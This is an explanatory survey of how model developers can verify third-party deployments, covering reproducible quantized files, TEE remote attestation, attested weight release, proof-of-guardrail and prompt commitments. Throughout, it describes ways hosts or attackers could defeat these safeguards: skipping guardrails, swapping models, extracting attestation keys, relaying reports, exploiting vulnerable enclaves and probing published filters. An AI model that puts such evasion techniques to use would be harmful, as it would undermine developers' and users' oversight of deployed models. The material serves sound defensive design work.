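Hash comparison works when the host runs exactly the files that the developer released. People who run open models on their own machines often use a quantized copy instead, which stores the weights at lower precision. Many of these copies are in GGUF, the file format of the popular program llama.cpp. A typical 4-bit copy divides the weights into small blocks and turns each weight into a whole number from 0 to 15. The software multiplies these numbers by each block's scale to recover roughly the original weights. The quantizing program searches for the scale that gives the smallest error. It can prioritize some weights with an importance matrix, a file of statistics gathered by running the model on sample text.

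The quantized file has a new hash, so the developer's signature no longer applies to it. CoSAI wants whoever makes the copy to sign it again. That signature identifies the maker but does not tie the copy to the signed original. The maker, usually a third party, could tamper with the weights and still produce a valid signature. Sharif's quantization record contains the hashes of both files, but it is still the maker's own statement that one came from the other. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, argue that the reliable way to link them is to quantize the original again and compare hashes. Nobody is likely to retrain a large model to check a hash, but quantization takes little enough computation to repeat. Liu and Tsai quantized models with up to 14 billion weights on one Apple computer and one workstation.

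Their study, published in October, defined the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of files that a third party can recreate bit for bit. To measure it, they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. For one file from each, they checked whether an outsider could get the original weights and any importance matrix, and whether the publisher had recorded the quantizing program's version and build environment. The environment includes the compiler (the tool that turned the source code into a working program), the processor type and the arithmetic settings.

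None of the 198 passed, compared with more than 96 percent of packages in Debian, a version of Linux with a long-running reproducibility effort.

The zero reflects what publishers disclosed. The weights and any importance matrix were available for 148 of the repositories, on a generous count that accepts a parent model's weights in place of a fine-tuned model's own. None of the 198 had a record of the build environment, and GGUF has no field for one. Liu and Tsai also searched the publishers' model descriptions and found the llama.cpp release in 19 of them, but did not find the compiler, processor type or arithmetic setting for the quantizing program in any.

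To test whether the model files were impossible to recreate, researchers tried to reproduce a 4-bit and an 8-bit file from each of four repositories, all from one unusually forthcoming publisher. Using only the published information, they could recreate just one of the eight files. The descriptions omitted two settings.

One was the recipe. The publisher had stored some of the model's tensors, the several hundred tables that hold its weights, at higher precision than the standard preset does. The description gave only the preset's name, although the file itself records the precision of each tensor. The other was floating-point contraction, in which the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation that rounds once instead of twice. The difference is tiny, but when two scales are almost equally good, it can change which one is chosen and therefore the numbers stored in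 that block.

Once Liu and Tsai supplied both settings, seven of the eight files matched on a workstation with an x86 processor, the usual kind in PCs. The table gives the number of matching tensors on that machine.

| Model | Tensors in each file | 4-bit: description only | 4-bit: both settings | 8-bit: description only | 8-bit: both settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
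| Qwen3.5-2B | 335 | 260 | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 441 | 341 | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 339 | 170 | at most 170 | 339 | 339 |

For the three newer models, contraction was already off by default on this workstation, so the whole improvement came from the recipe. The Arm-based Apple computer needed both settings for the 4-bit files and recreated five of the eight. The file that never matched came from an older llama.cpp release, which adapts the quantizing code to the processor of the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the publisher's.

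They also failed to recreate an importance matrix. They ran the same model on the same text, but none of the 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about one part in 18,000, yet using their version changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the quantized file. Publishers therefore have to release the exact matrix and include its hash in a signed record. According to Liu and Tsai, none of model signing, ML-BOM and Sharif's draft requires this, and none requires a description of the build environment that an outsider could use.

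Turning contraction off fixes the environment problem for newly made files. In a separate test, it made files of all four types identical on both machines, and the model's prediction error rose by 0.06 percent, too little to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make this llama.cpp's default was still open in September. Liu and Tsai propose that the maker of each copy then sign a list of its inputs, while independent rebuilders recreate the file and post the results in a public log. For popular sizes, a developer could more simply make and sign the quantized copies itself, so that the host only has to compare hashes.

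The trial covered one publisher, so it is unclear how many of the other repositories the same method would work for. Exact matches are worth pursuing because near matches are hard to judge. If legitimate copies can differ, a verifier has to tolerate some differences, and someone who deliberately alters weights may be able to stay within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai tested a statistical check that caught widespread random changes but could miss a small, targeted one. It also missed more when it had to allow for a wider range of build environments. The error limits in Sharif's quantization record have the same weakness. Even an exact match shows only that the copy is faithful, so it will not reveal harmful behaviour hidden in the original weights.

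### From the file to the running model

If the boiler chatbot's host is honest, verifying the developer's signed weights after downloading them will catch a damaged download, an outdated version or a file that an intruder has replaced. The developer learns much less, because the check runs on the host's machine and the host could report success without running it. The host could also verify the genuine model and then load a cheaper one. Checking immediately before loading doesn't prevent this, since the host controls both steps.

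On a classified network, signed model files would benefit the customer more than the developer. A signature would let the Department of War confirm that a new version of Claude was the one Anthropic had sent, and contractors could compare file hashes without revealing any prompts. But a signature would not settle the Department's worry about hidden behaviour, because Anthropic could sign a model that had such behaviour.

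The wrapper is harder to cover with signatures. The software firm could sign its system prompt and filter settings, but its code might send a different prompt or skip the filter, and the pages it retrieves from the boiler manuals change with every question. A developer can use remote attestation to get evidence of which weights are in memory when a customer asks about a boiler.

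## Remote attestation of the machines that run the model

Remote attestation depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area of a computer that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory, which neither the operating system nor the machine's operator should be able to read or change. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Newer Intel and AMD processors can put a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) inside a TEE, so a host can run ordinary model-serving software there. Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Tencent rent out these virtual machines.

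Most customers want trusted execution environments (TEEs) to keep data secret, but a developer checking on a host has more use for the hardware's ability to sign a statement of what software it loaded.

### How a machine proves what it has loaded

The basic exchange has five steps. In this example, the boiler chatbot's host is the prover and the developer is the verifier.

1. The host loads a software image into a TEE. The processor hashes the image and stores the result, called the measurement.
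2. The developer sends the host a random number that it has never used before.
3. The software in the TEE requests a report and supplies the random number to go into it. It can also supply hashes of other things, such as the weights it has loaded or the answer it has just produced.
4. The hardware signs the report, which contains the measurement and whatever the software supplied. The signing key stays in a protected part of the machine where the host should be unable to read it.
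5. The developer checks the report.

The developer follows a chain of certificates from the report's signature back to the chip maker to confirm that a genuine chip produced the report. It compares the measurement in the report with the value it expects. It also checks that the report contains the random number it supplied, since otherwise the host could send an old report from a machine the host has since reconfigured.

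To know which measurement to expect, the developer has to know exactly what software is in the image. It could build the image itself, but then the host would have to trust that the developer hadn't added a function that copies out customers' prompts. If the host builds the image, the developer has to trust that the host hasn't added one that copies out the model's weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, describes one remedy, a reproducible build, which both sides can run to check that they get the same image. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the final packaging.

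### Adding the GPU

Large models do most of their arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), which are separate devices with their own memory. NVIDIA's H100 and its successors have a TEE mode, in which the GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings. The GPU and the main processor's TEE agree on encryption keys at startup and use them to protect the data they exchange.

*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) combines the two reports with software that adds the GPU's report to the evidence the Intel processor signs. If a host attached an ordinary GPU instead, the verifier would find the GPU's report missing.

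A host can also connect an accelerator that has no TEE of its own to the processor's TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the data reaches the accelerator unencrypted.

### What the report covers

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to extend the evidence from the hardware to the weights. The processor measures the core of the operating system, its startup files and its startup command. The startup files include a program that checks the rest of the disk, where the serving software is stored. The serving software then hashes the weights. To load different weights undetected, a host would have to alter the serving software, and the disk check would catch the change.

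A developer knows the correct hash of its own weights, so it can use this evidence to establish the model's identity. The evidence also covers much of the configuration, since a quantized copy would have a different hash and the developer can read the approved serving code to see whether it honours the temperature a customer requests. Customers of a closed model learn less because they have no copy to hash. Cai and colleagues suggest that these customers check whether the model's name always goes with the same hash.

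The report omits everything outside the TEE. For the boiler chatbot, that includes the software firm's document search and the interface that might cut off a safety warning. The report also omits the system prompt, unless the serving software hashes it and adds the hash to the report. The software firm could run its own code in a TEE too, but somebody would then have to review every new version.

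The report also covers only one machine. A company hosting an open model could keep one attested machine to show anyone who asks for a report, and serve most of its customers from cheaper, unattested ones. Customers can protect themselves by checking the machine at the other end of their own connection. The developer isn't a party to those connections, so it needs another way to stop the host from running unapproved copies.

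### Releasing the weights only to approved software

A developer can keep the weights encrypted until the host's machine passes the check. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design for this. It would work as follows for a closed model behind the boiler chatbot.

The developer and the host agree on a software image that loads and runs the model. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the host, which can store them anywhere. A separate key service holds the decryption key. When the host starts a machine, the software in the TEE creates a new key pair and sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key. The service checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with that public key and sends back the result. Only the software in that TEE has the matching private key, so the host can relay the encrypted key but can't decrypt it.

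In the paper, this exchange is meant to keep the weights and the customers' prompts secret. A developer could also use it to enforce safeguards by putting the input and output guardrails in the approved image. If the host removed the output guardrail, the measurement would change and the key service would reject the request, leaving the host with encrypted files it couldn't use. When customers encrypt their prompts all the way into the TEE, guardrails that read the text have to run inside it anyway, because nothing else on the host's side can read the text.

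Attestation is probably most useful to a developer when a key service releases the decryption key for the model's weights only to machines that prove they are running approved software. An ordinary attestation report covers one machine, but every machine that needs the key must pass the key service's check. As long as nobody extracts the key or the decrypted weights, no copy of the model can run without the approved software. The key service can also log each release, which would give the developer a record of when and where the host started the model.

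The host could still answer some customers with a different model, since it can run one without a key. Key release is also useless for weights that are already public, so OpenAI could not use it to make hosts of the gpt-oss models keep their filters on.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. A service run by the cloud company that hosts the model is the most convenient, and some of these can already check TEE reports. But an intruder who took over the developer's cloud account could gain access to the key simply by changing a policy, and the cloud company could also access the key. This option therefore makes little sense if the developer wants to check the cloud company itself. A developer can instead run the service on its own machine, but must then secure the service and its network connection. It can also run the service inside the TEE, so that the key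 never leaves protected hardware. According to the paper, guidance from the research organisation RAND in effect requires this for models that would be especially dangerous if stolen.

*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an early version of such a system, which the security company OPAQUE released in September as the Weight Custody Manifest. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. The developer signs it together with a custodian, the party that runs the key service.

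OPAQUE's Imran Siddique sent two requests to a key service in a demonstration for the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. The service released a key to the approved software and withheld it from a modified version. Both requests used simulated hardware evidence and a placeholder key, so the demonstration tested only the decision rule. The 91 checks in the public test suite have the same limitation. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds.

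### Updates, revocation and the off switch

Every software update produces a new measurement, even if it changes only one line of a guardrail. The developer has to review the new image and add its measurement to the approved list before the host can switch to it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that one well-designed loading program could serve many models and would rarely need to change. Guardrails probably need more frequent updates, because developers revise them when users find ways around them. A developer could keep the guardrail's weights outside the image and have the approved software check the developer's signature on them. This would avoid a new image for every revision, but the software would have to reject old versions that still carry valid signatures.

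The developer also has to remove old measurements from the list. If an approved image turns out to have a security flaw, an attacker can start that image, obtain the key and use the flaw to steal the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack.

Removing a measurement prevents new releases of the key but doesn't affect machines that already hold it. OPAQUE's specification therefore requires the software to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving and erase the key if it fails to renew. Siddique cautions that the reference code alone cannot guarantee that the key has left the machine's memory. The software also needs a reliable clock, because a host that controlled the clock could make an expired permission look current.

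A short renewal interval lets the developer withdraw a flawed version quickly, but it makes the host more dependent on the key service. If the interval were an hour, an outage much longer than that would take the boiler chatbot offline.

For a military customer, this dependence would be a much bigger problem. The Department of War argued that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic answered that it had no kill switch, but a developer that controlled the renewals would have one. The Department could run the key service on its own network, but Anthropic would then have to trust the Department to refuse unapproved software. Running the key service in a TEE, with a list of measurements that neither side could change alone, might satisfy both. The Department could test the arrangement in advance, and renewals would not have to go through Anthropic. Anthropic could no longer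 withdraw a flawed version by itself, which the Department would presumably see as an advantage.

### Services in which the user does the checking

Most of the attested AI services on offer are designed for a different verifier, the person or company sending the prompt. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests too demanding for the company's phones and computers, and the user's device checks the server's software before sending any data. Meta's Private Processing does something similar for AI features in WhatsApp. Google Cloud offers businesses a tool that lets an application verify a server's TEE and then send it encrypted prompts. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a Stanford prototype in which a laptop checks a cloud machine that has an AMD processor and an H100.

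The developer Cohere sells businesses an encrypted version of its hosting service with similar protection. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read what customers send to it. Cohere plans to publish the serving software so auditors can confirm that it doesn't log or leak data. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* says that an Intel service checks the hardware evidence and that customers can see the result before they send anything.

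These services are designed to protect users from the operator, which in Apple's, Meta's and Cohere's case is also the company that built the system. They don't let an outside developer check how an integrator treats the developer's model. The same technology could make that possible, because anyone with the chip maker's public certificates can check a signed report. A developer could connect to a host as an ordinary customer and request a report, but it would cover only the machine that answered.

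Integrators would also need a common format, or each developer would ask for something different. Kovacs (2026), in *Linux Foundation to Govern TRACE, an Open Standard for AI Runtime Attestation*, reports that AMD, Intel, Microsoft, OPAQUE and the research institute TII developed an open standard for evidence about running AI agents and handed it to the Linux Foundation in August.

### From small classifiers to chat sessions

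Researchers have used the same hardware to attest to more than a model's hash. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) described an early system that ran small classifiers inside Intel's SGX and produced signed statements about their training data, their accuracy on a test set, and which model and input had produced a given output. The intended verifiers, who were customers, auditors and regulators, could combine these statements to learn that an answer came from a model with a certain accuracy score. The largest model had fewer than 15 million parameters, and all the computation had to stay on the processor, so the method couldn't handle a large language model.

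*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies remote attestation to safety tests. The model's owner loads encrypted weights into a trusted execution environment (TEE), and an auditor loads encrypted test questions, so neither sees the other's material. The TEE runs the tests and publishes a signed result in a public log. When a user sends a prompt, another TEE checks that the model it has loaded is the one in the log. It returns the answer with a signed record that links the answer, the model and the test score.

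The user is the verifier in this design, but a developer could act as the auditor. Suppose the boiler chatbot's software firm fine-tuned an open model and wanted to keep the new weights private. The developer could run its own safety tests on the fine-tuned model without seeing the weights or revealing the test questions. The score would apply only to the model, and the chatbot might behave differently once the firm added its system prompt and documents.

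Schnabl and colleagues also use a TEE to quantize models. The hardware signs a record containing the hashes of the original model and the quantized copy, so others can accept the copy without recreating it. This avoids the main difficulty that Liu and Tsai found with public quantized files. The method only helps with copies made this way, so publishers would have to adopt it.

PAL\*M, which shares three authors with Laminator, covers quantization, fine-tuning, evaluation and whole chat sessions on a processor and a GPU. Its intended verifiers are regulators and customers, who don't have to be online when the model runs. Another party requests the evidence and passes it on. An integrator could use PAL\*M to prove which model it fine-tuned and on which data, without disclosing either. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked the protocol with software that searches for logical flaws, and found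 that it met their security goals under their assumptions.

### What attestation costs

The three studies with measurements for language models compare different things. Cai and colleagues ran the same service with and without a TEE. Chantasantitam and colleagues measured the extra time that hashing and attestation took on a machine that already had a TEE. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors without a GPU. All the figures below are for Llama models with 8 billion parameters. A token is a word or part of a word.

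| Study | Test | Comparison | With TEE or attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Wait for first token, 1 request | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Cai and colleagues | Wait for first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Cai and colleagues | Output speed, 1 request | 117 tokens per second | 99 tokens per second |
| Cai and colleagues | Output speed, 64 requests at once | 971 tokens per second | 943 tokens per second |
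| Chantasantitam and colleagues | One question | 14.5 seconds | 43.3 seconds |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Session of 50 questions | 227.0 seconds | 256.2 seconds |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Cost of 100,000 tokens | $2.61 on a processor, $0.12 on a GPU | $5.80 |

Output speed fell by 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests. Cai and colleagues argue that providers care most about this figure because they charge by the token and serve many customers at once.

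The time for a single question tripled in PAL\*M, but about 27 of the extra 29 seconds went on hashing, mostly of the model itself. The 50-question session needed about the same amount of hashing in total. A host that keeps a model in protected memory for days could hash it once for all its customers. Producing the signed evidence took less than a second in both tests.

Attestable Audits cost about 48 times as much per token as running the model on a GPU. Most of the difference comes from using a CPU, since the TEE itself slightly more than doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a version on suitable GPUs could cost as little as five times the normal price, and Cai and colleagues' results suggest it may cost even less.

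None of these tests involved a model spread over many GPUs, as the largest models are. Data moving between those GPUs would also have to be secured, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic left outside the scope of their design. The overhead for a small model on one H100 is therefore weak evidence about the overhead of attesting a frontier model.

### Trust in the hardware

Attestation replaces trust in the host with trust in the companies that make the hardware, but the host and the hardware maker may be the same company. Amazon designs the Nitro system, runs the machines and vouches for the signatures, so a Nitro report can't give a developer independent evidence about Amazon. It is more useful for checking an integrator that rents machines from Amazon. Amazon has designed Nitro to keep its own staff out and promises this in its service terms. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that an outside security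 firm has reviewed the design.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several vendors' hardware, so that each verifier can choose which vendor to trust. But this would put the weights and test questions in several TEEs, and a flaw in any one TEE could leak them.

The host's physical access to its machines is harder to deal with. Researchers have shown that someone with the right equipment and physical access to a server can extract secrets from current TEEs, including the keys that sign attestation reports. When researchers published such attacks in 2025, Intel and AMD replied that their products weren't designed to stop physical attacks. PAL\*M doesn't cover them either. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature can't show whether it came from an authorised key or from one that an attacker has extracted.

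How much this matters depends on the integrator. A large cloud company has a lot to lose, and it would need staff to tamper with its servers and keep quiet about it. A small host that keeps its machines in its own building could tamper with them more easily. One successful attack could be enough, because the attacker could use a stolen signing key to forge attestations for software running outside a TEE until the chip maker revoked the key. If the weights were encrypted, the attacker could obtain the decryption key and then run the model without safeguards indefinitely. Attestation is therefore strong evidence against mistakes and easy substitutions, but much weaker evidence if the integrator is willing to attack its own hardware.

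A genuine report can also come from the wrong machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with ordinary web encryption. An attacker could let the user verify a legitimate server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. Meta's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

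OPAQUE's design addresses a related problem by encrypting the model's key for the TEE that produced the report. A machine that forwards another machine's report should therefore receive a key it can't decrypt. This seems a sensible defence, but Sardar's results are a good reason for outsiders to test it before a developer relies on it to protect valuable weights.

### Approved software can still be unsafe

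Bad software can pass all of these checks, because a measurement identifies the code without showing whether it is any good. Siddique gives the example of a serving program with a function that exports the weights. If the developer approves that program, the function will still work inside the TEE. The image also contains code from many other sources, such as the operating system and the Python language, and a flaw in any of it could let an attacker in. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend leaving out everything the model doesn't need and auditing the rest.

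Similarly, the approved image might contain a guardrail filter and a setting that lets some requests skip it, perhaps for testing. The measurement would be correct and the key service would release the weights, but some of the boiler chatbot's answers would reach customers unchecked. The developer would have to find that setting when it reviewed the code, or require evidence with each answer that the filter had run. Jin and colleagues built their proof-of-guardrail system to provide such evidence.

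## Proving that a required safeguard ran

Jin and colleagues designed proof-of-guardrail for cases where an integrator advertises a guardrail for its AI agent but skips it or sets it up wrongly, whether carelessly or deliberately. Such a company usually won't let outsiders inspect the agent, because its system prompt and other instructions are trade secrets.

### How proof-of-guardrail works

The design divides the product into a public wrapper program, which contains an open-source guardrail and its settings, and the integrator's private agent. The integrator starts the wrapper in a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The wrapper loads the agent as a secret input only after this measurement, so the agent doesn't affect the measurement and nobody outside the company needs to see it.

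Jin and colleagues built a version for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and posts messages for its owner. Inside the TEE, they ran a small local server that was OpenClaw's only way to reach a language model, so every prompt, tool call and answer had to pass through it. The server applied the guardrails and forwarded the agent's requests to GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model running elsewhere.

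When the agent answers, the wrapper program hashes the user's message together with the response. The hardware then signs a report containing that hash and the measurement. As in any remote attestation, the user checks the certificates, which led back to Amazon in this test, and compares the measurement with one computed from the published wrapper program. The user then hashes the message they sent together with the response they received, and checks that the result matches the hash in the report.

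The check takes about five milliseconds and works offline. If everything matches, the published program produced this response to this message. If the program's code also has no way to bypass the guardrail, the guardrail must have run.

Jin and colleagues also put a bot on the messaging service Telegram. In their example, the bot advises a user against putting $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token and offers a report. The evidence is weaker in this version because the hash covers only the response, not the user's question. A boiler chatbot built this way could produce a signed "Yes, that is safe" in answer to a harmless question, and a dishonest operator could then show it to a customer who had asked about a blocked flue.

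### Tampering, delay and cost

To test the system, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail's code 10 times, a random byte of the report 100 times and the response 100 times. Verification correctly failed every time. The trials show that the hashes and signatures work, but they did not include an attacker looking for a way around the guardrail.

The researchers ran two guardrails, the content filter Llama Guard 3 and the fact checker Loki, in the trusted execution environment (TEE) and on an ordinary machine to compare the two setups.

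| Step | Ordinary machine | TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 30% |
| Agent's response, content-safety test | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38% |
| Loki fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 28% |
| Agent's response, fact-checking test | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 25% |

Jin and colleagues report an average slowdown of 34 percent, which matches the average for the two content-safety rows. The average across all four rows is 30 percent. Producing a signed report took about another 100 milliseconds. A customer waiting for a chatbot would barely notice that delay, though Loki is slow on any machine.

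The machine with the TEE cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as a small ordinary machine that could run OpenClaw. Amazon's system needs a larger machine because it keeps the whole software image, including the operating system, in memory. The difference comes to about $130 a month, which a firm with paying customers could easily afford.

### A guardrail can run and still fail

Llama Guard 3 missed nearly half of the unsafe examples, and 41 percent of the examples it flagged were harmless. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe examples caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.56. Loki did better, with an F1 of 0.76 on false claims. Scores like these are why Jin and colleagues warn that their proof is not a proof of safety.

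Publishing the guardrail also helps a dishonest integrator, which can test wording on its own copy until some gets through. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that presents valid proofs alongside misleading advice. They suggest that users insist on guardrails that researchers have tested thoroughly, and they expect most users to rely on the community's judgement of which ones qualify.

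The private agent is another weak point. If it can run commands inside the TEE, it might disable the guardrail after the hardware has taken its measurement. Jin and colleagues recommend letting the integrator load only text, such as prompts, and no executable code.

In their own test, part of the guardrail ran outside the TEE. The wrapper program sent text to Llama Guard through OpenRouter, so the report could show that the program made the call but not which model answered it. The program can confirm that it has reached the genuine OpenRouter service, but the user still has to trust OpenRouter and the host behind it. Running the guardrail's model inside the TEE would solve this identity problem, but would need a much larger machine or a GPU with a TEE mode.

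### When the developer is the verifier

A model developer could use the same reports to check on an integrator by writing the wrapper program itself and requiring the integrator to use it. The program would not have to be public, since only the developer and the integrator would need to inspect it. Outsiders would then have no copy of the guardrail to practise bypassing, but the integrator would still have one unless the guardrail's weights were encrypted when sent to the TEE.

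The division between public and private parts would let the boiler chatbot's software firm change its private instructions every day without sending the developer a new program to review. But the firm's document search is executable code. If the firm puts the search in the approved program, the developer has to review every change to it. If the firm runs the search elsewhere, the guardrail can check the passages that come back, but the report won't show whether they came from the customer manual or the technicians' manual.

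Unlike the user, the developer doesn't have the message or the response unless it runs the model or the firm hands over its customers' conversations. Without the text, the developer can check the signature and the measurement but can't match the hash to an exchange, so it learns only that the approved program handled some conversation. If a customer later complains and supplies the text, the developer can use the hash to check whether that answer came from the approved program.

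If the interface cuts the last line of an answer, a user who hashes the displayed text will get a mismatch, but a developer who checks a copy of the full response will not. The user can therefore detect such cuts more reliably than the developer, at least if the user's checking tool comes from someone other than the software firm.

### Committing to a system prompt without revealing it

The system prompt is in the private part of the product, and a bad one can undermine a good guardrail. *TOPLOC* (2025), which proposes a way to check a host's computation, lists adding an undisclosed system prompt among the changes a host could make to steer a model's answers. Without revealing the prompt's text, the integrator can use a hash to show the developer that it hasn't changed.

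The software firm and the developer could agree in their contract that the firm will add a long random number to its system prompt, hash the two together and give the developer the hash. Whenever the approved wrapper program loads a system prompt and random number, it computes their hash and includes it in the signed report. The developer compares this with the hash it has on file. In a dispute, the firm reveals the prompt and the random number, and the developer can check that they produce the same hash. Cryptographers call this a commitment, because the firm can't later produce a different prompt that matches the hash.

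The random number prevents the developer from guessing the prompt, since many system prompts reuse stock phrases and the developer could otherwise hash likely prompts until one matched. If a prompt includes the date or the customer's name, its hash would change constantly. The firm could commit to a template instead, but the commitment wouldn't cover whatever the program inserts into the template.

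Researchers use commitments for other parts of a service too. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a method for auditing model providers, the provider publishes a hash of its model, which commits the provider to one set of weights without disclosing them. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) has the provider commit to a whole configuration, including number formats, hidden prompts and the rule for choosing each word. The provider then proves that an answer fits the configuration without revealing the prompts.

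A commitment shows that the prompt is the same as before, but not whether it is any good. The developer wouldn't know whether the boiler chatbot's prompt still tells people who smell gas to leave the house. An auditor whom both companies trust could read the prompt once and confirm its hash. Alternatively, the developer could put the gas instruction in the approved program and let the firm add private text after it. The private text might contradict the instruction, so an auditor would probably still need to read it.

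### The coverage problem

A valid proof shows only that one response took the approved path. The software firm could run the approved program just for people who ask for proof. If the developer receives 900 valid reports, it can't tell whether the chatbot answered 900 questions that day or 9,000.

The Telegram bot shows how this could happen, since it supplies a report only when a user asks for one or the agent rates the question as important enough. If every response came with a report, users who look for it would notice when one was missing, but most boiler owners wouldn't look.

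*Trust, but verify* (2025) makes the same objection to attesting models. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) proposes a method meant to stop a provider from serving users a cheap model while answering the verifier's questions with the genuine one. The provider must commit to a record of the model's internal activity before learning what the verifier will ask. According to the paper, a cheating provider either gets caught or has to do as much computation as an honest one, which removes the saving.

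That deterrent suits model substitution, where the motive is to save money. It would do less to stop firms from switching off guardrails, which usually cost much less to run than the model. A firm is more likely to switch off a filter because it blocks legitimate customers, and the temptation would be considerable if false alarms were as common as they were in Jin and colleagues' test of Llama Guard. Covert tests of the finished product can catch some of these cases.

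### Serving the model only to approved wrappers

A stronger remedy is to block every other path to the model. If the developer runs the model, its API could reject every request that doesn't come from an approved wrapper program with a valid report. A host could do this for the developer, but the developer would then need evidence about the host. For weights on an integrator's own machines, attested key release has a similar effect.

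*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a protocol that could support such a check for an ordinary application. The verifier sends a random number while setting up an encrypted connection. A security chip on the application's machine signs that number together with a record of the software the machine started with. A background program then measures the application's code and hashes the result with the same number. The measurement covers code, so a developer would still need a commitment for a system prompt that the application loads later.

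With this arrangement, a firm that wanted unfiltered answers from the developer's model would have to break the TEE or find a flaw in the approved program. It could still send some requests to a different model, for example through an OpenRouter fallback list. It could also alter an answer after the approved program releases it, or save old answers and show them to new customers.

*VeriRouter* (2026) addresses part of this gap with proofs that a router followed its approved rules, without exposing the router's private data. The proofs add 4.08 seconds when the router chooses a model for every turn of a conversation, but only 0.11 seconds when it keeps one model for the whole session. The shorter delay would be acceptable for most chatbots. But the proofs would again not cover customers' requests that bypass the router.

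*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another approach, a device at a data centre's boundary that hashes everything entering or leaving a cluster of AI machines. The operator keeps the original text. When the verifier picks a hash, the operator has to supply the work behind it, and a separate facility repeats that work to check whether it produces the same hash. Hashing every network packet separately would mean storing an enormous number of hashes, while using a single hash for a whole month would force the facility to repeat a month of computing. The operator can't leave conversations out of this record, as it could with a log it wrote itself. However, the record covers only one cluster, and a firm could send its unfiltered traffic to another.

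### Apps that prove which build they are

When an AI product is a phone app, part of the wrapper runs on the customer's phone. Phone makers already offer client attestation, which lets a server check that the app contacting it is a genuine build.

In Apple's version, App Attest, the device's security hardware creates a key pair for the app and Apple certifies the public key. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server then sends the app a one-time challenge and gets back a signed statement. The server checks that the certificates lead to Apple, that the statement includes the challenge, and that the app's identifier, version and distribution channel are as expected. The app can then sign later requests with its private key. A counter rises with each signature, so the server can spot a copied request. Google's equivalent for Android tells a server whether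 a request comes from the genuine app, installed by Google Play, on a certified device, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*.

Two AI developers now act as verifiers in this process. Anthropic's *App Attest for iOS and macOS apps* describes a test version of a service for apps that call Claude directly from an Apple device. An installation proves that it is an unmodified build of a registered app and receives an access token that lasts an hour. Google offers a similar check through Firebase AI Logic, a gateway between apps and its Gemini models. When an app's owner turns on the check, the gateway rejects requests without a valid attestation, and the owner can also require a new token for every request. Google blocks access to some commonly abused models unless the check is on, and in July 2026 it began turning the check on for new projects. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks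 AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reported that all remaining projects would follow in November, although owners could delay until 21 January 2027.

These services mainly stop strangers from using an integrator's account, which should make shadow APIs harder to run. They provide much less evidence about the integrator's own safeguards. To register an app with Anthropic, a company enters its Apple team number and the app's identifier, and the documented steps include no review of the app's code. The boiler firm could release a version of its app that hides safety warnings, and that version would pass as genuine.

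A developer could go further by reviewing each version of the app and accepting requests only from approved versions. This might let it check the interface, which the other methods in this section can't check. But the fields Apple describes don't include a hash of the app's code, so the developer would have to trust that the version number belongs to the build it reviewed. The app could also download a new system prompt after it starts.

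Firebase addresses the last problem by letting an app's owner store its prompts on Google's servers and have the gateway reject any request that supplies its own prompt. Firerun also reports that owners can now run their own moderation code on the server before and after every Gemini request. Moving parts of the wrapper onto the developer's machines leaves the integrator with less to prove, though the integrator still writes the prompts and the moderation code.

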